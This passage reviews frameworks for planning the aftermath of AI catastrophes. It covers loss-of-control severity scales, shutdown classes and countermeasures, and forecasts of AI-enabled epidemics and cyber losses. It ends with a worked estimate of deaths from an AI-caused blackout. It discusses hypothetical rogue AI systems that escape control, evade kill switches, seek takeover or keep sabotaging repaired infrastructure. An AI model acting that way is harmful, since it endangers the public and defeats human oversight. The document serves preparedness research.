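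- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold for a national-level event in the US Strategic National Risk Assessment.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage or suffering that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent harm, meaning human extinction.

The severity scale runs from 0 to 100, with economic impact as a proxy. On the chart, $1.4 billion corresponds to 62 and $555 trillion to 100. These two points fit a logarithmic scale,

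$$s=100\times\frac{\log x}{\log(5.55\times10^{14})}$$

where $x$ is the loss in dollars. Ten extra points then mean a loss about 30 times as large. A logarithmic scale makes sense for events that differ so much in size, and it gives officials something more definite than "devastating".

Dollar losses are a poor measure of deaths. A cyberattack that stops card payments and an outbreak that kills thousands of people could each cost $50 billion, and both would then score about 73. A health ministry couldn't treat them as similar, though a finance ministry might. DHS kept such harms separate in its 2011 assessment.

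The middle grade is also broad. If its lower limit is $1.4 billion, as the chart suggests, the top of the scale is about 400,000 times higher. A costly software failure and a pandemic that kills billions but leaves survivors could both count as bounded. Stix and colleagues say the boundaries aren't exact, and they leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain.

Persistence describes only how hard it is to stop the harm, so an event can have low persistence and a long recovery. For example, operators might shut down an AI system within an hour of it wrecking a region's large transformers, but the region could still need more than a year to replace them.

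Most of the playbook's practical advice is about prevention, such as limiting the jobs and permissions that people give to AI systems. In its own summary, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the organisation notes that once control is lost, attention shifts to "response and recovery (where possible)", but it doesn't describe what recovery would involve. Yet Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that society can avoid the threat forever, because even a well-aligned system can malfunction. If the yearly probability of a serious incident is $p$, the probability of at least one in $n$ years is

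$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

A hypothetical risk of 1 per cent a year amounts to 26 per cent over 30 years. The more convincing their argument is, the more a government needs a plan for the aftermath.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) includes another scale, meant for the warning phase. Level 5 of the scale involves "harm at scale" with few options for containment. That description does not distinguish a thousand deaths from a billion, which an official would need to know.

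### Does RAND count the harm from countermeasures?

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assesses drastic measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, including a global internet shutdown. The paper covers the containment phase and describes the harm to people without quantifying it. For example, an unprepared internet shutdown would cause "massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being", depending on which services failed and for how long.

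Vermeer would allow the most destructive option only if it did more harm to the AI's aims than to people's efforts to survive. This is the right comparison, but the paper doesn't estimate how many people would die or how long recovery would take, although it does give figures for some of the engineering. In discussing another option, Vermeer writes that "post-crisis recovery might be a secondary concern". This could be a reasonable priority during an attack that threatened everyone, but someone else would then have to plan the recovery beforehand.

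Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, so prevention matters most and governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies were building their own emergency brakes by September 2026, although researchers didn't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. Doubts about containment justify investing in prevention, but they also strengthen the case for planning relief, since a failed attempt could leave people with damage from both the AI and the countermeasures.

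### China's recovery phase

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents as hazards to prepare for, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). Chinese law divides the handling of an emergency into four phases: prevention, early warning, rescue, and "recovery and reconstruction". A national standards committee has adopted the same phases for incidents involving generative AI.

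Zhang and colleagues suggest measures for each phase. In the last phase, they want companies to investigate what went wrong without assigning blame, update their safety policies and rehearse past incidents. These measures would help prevent another emergency, but they wouldn't restore services such as hospitals. Zhang and colleagues compare their interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

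They also define an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Near that threshold, China's ordinary disaster services could presumably handle relief and rebuilding, so a separate plan for AI might add little. A nationwide loss of power or communications would be different, because those services depend on both.

### Response, recovery and resilience

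Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who had peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, comes closest to planning for the aftermath. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, Gruetzemacher observes that very little work addresses what to do after an AI system begins operating outside human control. The framework's two main parts are response, which means containing the system and then making sure it can't return, and resilience, which means preparing infrastructure and institutions in advance. A shorter third part, on recovery, is closely tied to resilience. The framework doesn't cover detection or verification, meaning confirmation that the danger is real.

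Gruetzemacher sorts incidents into three classes by how much critical infrastructure the authorities would have to restrict. Class 0 requires no significant restrictions, Class 1 requires substantial ones, and Class 2 requires a widespread emergency shutdown. A Class 2 response would probably disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for threats such as the imminent disempowerment of humanity.

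Gruetzemacher proposes that the authorities move to a higher class of response once the damage to society exceeds a threshold, which should roughly equal the damage the response would do. Tying the decision to consequences is sensible, but the relevant damage is the future damage a shutdown would prevent, since it can't undo past damage. If an incident has killed 10,000 people but is already over, a shutdown that kills 1,000 only adds to the toll. Officials also shouldn't wait for 1,000 deaths if an incident has killed 26, as in Robot Insurgency, but is likely to kill a million more. The framework has no estimate of the damage from a Class 1 or Class 2 response, so nobody could yet set the thresholds.

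A shutdown does more harm the longer it lasts, and it has to last until officials are confident that the AI system won't return. Fallout decays at a known rate, so people sheltering after a nuclear attack could estimate how long to wait, but officials would have no such rate to rely on with a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher considers leaving some restrictions in place indefinitely, so that a country might get its electricity back but not its computer networks. Governments would be unlikely to choose this unless the damage had been close to existential.

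Winter's 1963 condition for survival, that production must catch up with needs before stocks run out, could help planners here. Suppose that a country has 30 days of food in stock and, without computer networks, can still produce and deliver 40 per cent of what people need. The stocks then last

$$\frac{30}{1-0.4}=50\text{ days}$$

If paper orders and manual controls raise deliveries to 70 per cent, the stocks last 100 days. These figures are invented, but a government could measure its real stocks and test deliveries in a drill.

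The framework takes up all four questions about consequences, but mostly without numbers:

| Question | What Gruetzemacher covers | What has no number |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | Harm to billions from lost medical care, food and water | Deaths |
| Infrastructure and government | Loss of networks and power, supply-chain collapse, continuity of government | Extent and length of the outages |
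| Conditions for survivors | Supplies of food, medicine and energy | Size of the stocks needed |
| Recovery | Priorities for restoration and a standard for its quality | Time to recover |

Kahn's table of postwar states measured recovery only by the number of years the economy would take to recover. Gruetzemacher adds that a recovery would also be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power or left society unable to change course later. If an emergency government restored electricity within a year but then refused to give up its powers, the economy might have recovered by Kahn's measure, but Gruetzemacher would still consider the recovery inadequate.

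The recovery plan covers only cases in which people can regain control at great cost. Gruetzemacher reasons that if people can't regain control, no response or recovery plan is needed, and concentrates on preventing such cases. This resembles RAND's "not applicable" entry of 2024, but Gruetzemacher concedes in a footnote that these cases won't always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Some would leave people alive in a permanently dystopian or marginal position. These people would still need food and medical care, which the framework doesn't plan for.

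Gruetzemacher suggests starting resilience work with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after catastrophes that destroy harvests or disrupt trade. No state has acted on that research, according to the paper, and the public can't tell whether DHS has plans that would survive a nationwide loss of infrastructure. Medicines and energy also need attention. Natural gas supplies could be especially vulnerable in cold countries in midwinter, so a shutdown then might kill many more people than the same shutdown in summer.

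Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown when they need one, and that this willingness might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. It could also make mistaken shutdowns more likely. If preparations halved the deaths from a shutdown but made leaders three times as likely to order one by mistake, expected deaths from mistaken shutdowns would rise by half. As a safeguard, Gruetzemacher proposes requiring extremely high confidence that the threat is real before a Class 2 shutdown, but concedes that officials may be unable to reach that confidence quickly.

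## Whether an AI catastrophe can be modelled through to recovery

Gruetzemacher's framework covers deaths, survivors and recovery but has almost no figures for them. There are four arguments against trying to produce such figures: AI causes no distinct kind of damage to model, extinction would leave no one to recover, a hostile AI would never let recovery begin, and prevention is a better use of the effort. Each argument holds for only some AI catastrophes.

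### Damage without a known cause

RAND used a version of the first argument in 2024, when it marked recovery from an AI catastrophe "not applicable". Its premises are:

1. To estimate damage, an analyst has to know what causes it, such as a blast wave, volcanic ash or a virus.
2. AI has no physical effect of its own and could do harm in more ways than anyone can list.
3. Therefore nobody can build a damage model for AI.

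Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) support the second premise in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk modelling. They explain that engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, whereas AI systems have general abilities and operate in open-ended environments. The harm AI systems do also depends on who uses them and how vulnerable the targets are.

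AI could do much of its harm through a pandemic, a power failure or a war, so analysts can still use existing models of those events. *Extinction of the human species* lists three routes from AI to a global catastrophe, including warfare and sciences such as biology. Despite their own objection, Jackson and colleagues also look for ways to model the harm. They concentrate on AI-assisted cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some kinds of loss of control.

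Borrowed models still leave something out. The total expected harm is

$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,x_i+H_u$$

where $p_i$ and $x_i$ are the probability and damage of each of the $n$ cases that someone has modelled, and $H_u$ is the expected harm from everything else. For a very capable AI, $H_u$ could be the larger part, and nobody knows how to estimate it. That is a good reason not to present the sum as the total risk from AI. It is a poor reason to do without the individual terms, since a hospital has to prepare for particular kinds of harm anyway.

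The borrowed models may also need changes. One based on storm damage, for example, assumes that nobody is interfering with the repair crews.

Analysts who identify the cause of the damage don't always go on to study its consequences. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm for six kinds of AI catastrophe. The pathway for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons ends at "mass injury and loss of lives", the point at which an epidemiologist's analysis would begin. Chin observes that the literature often neglects second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment.

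### Extinction and attacks that never stop

Recovery requires survivors by definition, but only the most severe AI catastrophes would kill everyone. The argument from extinction therefore rules out modelling recovery only in those cases.

Experts who take the danger seriously give a substantial chance to catastrophes that most people would survive. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 10 per cent if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and at 2 per cent if it is slow. Ten per cent of humanity is about 800 million people, so an event just over the threshold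 would leave more than 7 billion alive.

Respondents to the same survey estimated the chance, by the end of 2050, of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. In a separate survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths. None of these thresholds has an upper limit, so the answers cover extinction as well as many outcomes that leave survivors.

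Catastrophes short of extinction matter even if extinction is far worse, because, as RAND's extinction study noted, the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

The argument that a hostile AI could keep acting is harder to answer. Estimates of recovery normally start when the damage stops, but an AI system outside human control might attack each power station as soon as engineers repaired it, leaving no period after the damage in which to recover.

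This fits a permanent loss of control, but not most misuse. A pathogen that a terrorist made with AI can spread without further help from the AI. It also doesn't fit failures that people contain. If operators shut down a faulty system within a day, repairs can begin the next morning.

Analysts can do something even when the attacks continue. Suppose that an attacker disables a share $a$ of the working equipment each month, and crews repair a share $b$ of the broken equipment. The share out of service eventually settles at

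$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

If $a$ is 5 per cent and $b$ is 20 per cent, a fifth of the equipment stays out of service. There is no date of recovery, but a planner can work out how people would live with four fifths of the grid. Ukrainians had to live with a reduced supply from October 2022, when Russia began to attack their power system repeatedly and engineers restored part of the supply between attacks. The calculation is useless only if the AI can stop repairs altogether. Then $b$ is zero, all of the equipment eventually fails, and recovery depends on whether people can regain control.

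### Prevention or preparation

The argument for prevention is that money and researchers are limited, and that preventing a catastrophe avoids all of the harm while preparing for it avoids only some. Both premises are true. But a prevention programme rarely makes a catastrophe impossible. It lowers the probability $p$ by some amount $\Delta p$, while preparation lowers the number of deaths $D$ by some amount $\Delta D$. For the same money, prevention saves more lives on average only if

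$$\Delta p\,D>p\,\Delta D,\quad\text{or}\quad \frac{\Delta p}{p}>\frac{\Delta D}{D}$$

If a catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill a million people, a programme that cuts the probability by a tenth saves 1,000 lives a year in expectation. Spending the same money on hospitals and food reserves would save 2,000 if it cut the deaths by a fifth. When the catastrophe would cause extinction, preparation usually saves nobody, so prevention is a much better use of the money.

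This comparison depends on the share of deaths that preparation could avert, which only consequence analysis can estimate. Anyone who says that prevention is the better use of money is already assuming a value for that share. The total number of deaths does not affect the comparison, although a government needs it to decide how much to spend overall.

Advocates of prevention can fairly answer that prevention itself gets very little money. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), citing the economists Growiec and Prettner, reports that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020 and billions on making AI more capable. It also cites a review of ordinary disaster programmes in which the median benefit was about four times the cost. Neither figure is enough to decide how to divide the next million dollars. But a first estimate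 of consequences would take very little away from prevention, because it would need only a few analysts for a few months.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

Some researchers have already quantified harm from AI. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed more than 100,000 people. "LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The researchers also asked how various AI abilities and safeguards would change that likelihood.

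| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 per cent |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5 per cent |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25 per cent |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4 per cent |

If the condition in the last two rows held, the safeguards would lower the annual probability of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points. This would save at least 850 lives a year in expectation.

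According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, the AI ability in the second row already existed by April 2025, although most participants had expected it after 2030. A later experiment suggests that an AI's success on that test doesn't easily translate into laboratory skill for the people using it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6 per cent completed the three main tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who could also use AI models from the summer of 2025. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the tasks.

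After learning the results, the survey respondents lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. This seems reasonable, because the trial provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The disagreement among the respondents is more worrying than the median. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

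The forecasts include deaths only as a threshold and don't cover how long hospitals are overwhelmed or when schools and factories reopen. Existing pandemic models could estimate much of this for a chosen disease and response.

### Models of cyberattack losses

Cyberattacks are common enough for analysts to use past data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine types of attack, from simple fraud to sabotage of infrastructure. In each, the expected yearly loss is roughly

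$$L=N\,m\,q\,d$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $m$ the attempts each makes in a year, $q$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $d$ the damage from a success. Because the factors multiply, modest changes add up. If AI raised all four by 20 per cent, losses would roughly double.

Murray and colleagues first used past incidents to estimate losses without AI. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular test problems. The experts gave a best guess and a range, discussed their reasons and answered again. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts, because the full set required thousands of estimates.

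The best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine models and reduced them in the other two, which cover espionage by elite state hackers and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were narrower than the original data supported. In the one scenario that human experts also assessed, their estimate of the increase in losses could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Murray and colleagues sensibly advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that experts can see exactly where they disagree with each other.

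The nine models count only money, "for simplicity", although the paper notes that attacks on critical infrastructure could kill people. Replacing $d$ with the number of deaths per successful attack would turn the two models of such attacks into rough models of mortality, without changing the rest of the calculation. Recovery is harder to add, because a total in dollars doesn't show how long anything was out of service.

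Two more sets of estimates are in dollars. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports a pilot survey of experts on worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The experts considered a scenario in which AI gave many moderately skilled attackers abilities that only the best had before. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion in damage during 2026 roughly tripled, and expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses for 2031 if AI progress was rapid and $46 billion if it was slow.

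### Economists on growth and mortality

Economists have instead asked how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. According to *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty*, Charles Jones's 2024 model suggests that AI carrying an existential risk calls for great care unless it also greatly increases life expectancy.

A simplified calculation shows why life expectancy matters so much. Suppose that people alive today have on average $L$ years left, and that AI would either kill everyone now, with probability $p$, or add $g$ years to each life. Developing it increases the expected years of life if

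$$(1-p)(L+g)>L,\quad\text{or}\quad p<\frac{g}{L+g}$$

For someone with 40 years left to live and 10 more to gain, the highest acceptable risk of extinction under the formula is 20 per cent. Few people would accept that risk, partly because the formula gives no weight to anyone born later. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* instead values all generations equally. It estimates what the world would gain from halving every human-caused catastrophic risk for a century, first in expected years of human survival and then in money.

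*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress in general against its dangers. It converts expert forecasts into yearly risks and finds that the risk of a genetically engineered pandemic nearly doubles after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points, before falling after 2050. This sort of analysis can help people decide how fast to develop a technology.

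None of these calculations produces a recovery date. In the simplified formula, everyone either dies or lives longer. If the measure is years of human survival, a 20-year collapse counts the same as a 500-year one, provided the species survives both. Adding a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of people would make the answer depend on how long the other 90 per cent lived in poverty.

### Feeding people and rebuilding industry

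A small literature examines recovery from a collapse, whatever caused it. *Extinction of the human species* cites Maher and Baum (2013), MacAskill (2022) and Belfield (2023) on the factors that could lead to recovery or extinction. It also describes a scheme with three layers of defence: prevention, response and resilience. It includes the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that cities would quickly become uninhabitable if power and food supplies failed.

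Such work could help answer the sixth question, on recovery, because it examines what survivors would need to rebuild. MacAskill, for example, worries that people have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach, which could slow a second industrial revolution. An AI catastrophe would not change the coal supply, but it might leave survivors unable to trust the computers that held their technical manuals.

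Research on food is more quantitative. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) models how a global loss of electrical infrastructure would affect yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and lists cyberattacks among the possible causes. Without electricity, industry could no longer supply farmers with fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Yields would fall by 15 to 37 per cent in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers rationed their stocks, and by 35 to 48 per cent once those stocks ran out.

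Farmers currently feed about a third of the world's cereals to animals. If people ate that grain instead, it could make up for much of the total loss. But the losses would be greatest in places that use the most machinery and fertiliser, including much of Europe and the Americas, and moving grain between continents without fuel or working ports would be very difficult. To estimate famine deaths, an analyst would therefore need a model of transport and rationing, including how governments behave, as well as the model of yields.

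### A long power failure in the form of Kahn's table

A regional blackout is a good case to try because researchers have measured the effects of real ones. Like the Cold War studies, this example assumes that the attack happens. An AI system runs a cyberattack that cuts off electricity to 100 million people in the United States. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that a blackout of this size would have to last about a week to do $100 billion in damage. Such a blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far.

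The best recent evidence on deaths from blackouts comes from Spain and Portugal, which lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the next two days, with a range from 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over were particularly affected. The study found no increase in Portugal. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) earlier estimated 147 deaths in Spain over three days, but its range included zero. Officials reported only eight deaths from the blackout, so a count of the obvious victims would have missed most of the estimated deaths.

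Two longer outages help extend the estimate. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell attributed about 90 extra deaths in New York City to the blackout of August 2003, which lasted up to 29 hours there. After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February. A Harvard-led survey found that households went without electricity for an average of 84 days.

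| Outage | Extra deaths per million people | Length | Deaths per million per day without power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 3.4 | 10 hours | 8 |
| New York City, 2003 | 11 | 29 hours | 9 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 900 | 84 days | 11 |

The rates in the last column are surprisingly similar, but some of this must be coincidence. The Puerto Rican figure includes deaths from the storm and from damage to roads and hospitals, and Portugal had no measurable increase. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of the Tokyo area, also finds little effect on mortality and notes that season and time of day matter. Still, ten deaths per million people per day is a usable first guess, and it gives the following table for 100 million people.

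| Time without power | Deaths | Conditions for survivors | Time to recover | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours | About 340 (60 to 610) | Stopped trains and lifts, failing medical devices at home | About a day | Why Spain and Portugal differed |
| One week | About 7,000 | Little cash, fuel or running water; hospitals on backup power | Days to weeks if equipment is intact | No measured case of this size |
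| Twelve weeks | About 90,000 | Shortages of food, medicine and clean water | Months, or years if transformers are destroyed | Separating the outage from the hurricane |
| One year | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No comparable outage |

The death toll in the first row is the Spanish result scaled up, and the toll in the third is the Puerto Rican result scaled up. The second row assumes that people die at a constant rate, which is doubtful. Deaths could speed up after a few days, when generators run out of fuel, or slow down as neighbours and officials find the people at greatest risk. The Spanish range alone would allow 1,000 to 10,000 deaths in a week.

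The third row could easily be several times too high or too low. Ships and aircraft brought supplies to Puerto Rico from places that had power, and supplying 100 million people that way would be much harder. But the estimate in a declassified report for the National Academy of Sciences was only "hundreds or even thousands of deaths" if an attack on the grid caused blackouts lasting weeks or months during extreme weather, according to Security Magazine's *Thousands Could Die in Power Grid Attack* (2012).

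The available claims about a year without power aren't good enough to use. Fox News repeats "some estimates" that up to 90 per cent of Americans could die within a year of an electromagnetic pulse, but it names no source. A pulse would also destroy equipment that a cyberattack might leave intact.

Studies describe survivors' conditions much more often than they measure them. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, people in 2030 can't withdraw money or buy food, and ventilators are about to stop. The article then turns to coordination between agencies and gives no death toll. A 2015 scenario by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge left 93 million people without power. Carrier Management (2015) reports that the scenario included failing water pumps, closed ports and a rise in mortality. The number of people without water after three, seven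 and 30 days would be more useful to a city than either description.

Another gap is whether social order would survive a long blackout. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) reports that unrest caused up to 80 per cent of the economic damage from New York's 1977 blackout, whereas a similar blackout in 1965 caused no unrest. It concludes that riots after blackouts are rare. That fits outages of a day or two, but there is little evidence about a region of 100 million people in the third month of an outage.

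Johansmeyer also argues that the Lloyd's scenario exaggerates the cost, because it puts economic losses at $243 billion to more than $1 trillion, while the 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people and cost less than $10 billion. This comparison leaves out how long people were without power. The 2003 blackout cost at most $200 per person and lasted a day or two for most of those affected. GovAI's figure is similar, at about $140 per person per day. At that rate, the lower Lloyd's estimate corresponds to a blackout of about 18 days, so it is less exaggerated than the comparison with 2003 suggests.

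Recovery time depends mostly on what the attack breaks. Johansmeyer points out that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible, in which case power could return within days. Large transformers, however, could take years to replace. Kahn's table allowed one year for economic recovery after 2 million deaths, but in Puerto Rico, where about 3,000 people died, it took about 11 months just to restore power to nearly everyone.

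All four rows also depend on the assumption that the attack ends when the power goes out. If the AI stayed active and kept disabling equipment, engineers would have to remove it from the control systems before they could rely on any repair. Studies of storms and accidents contain no data on how long that takes, so AI researchers would have to fill this gap themselves.
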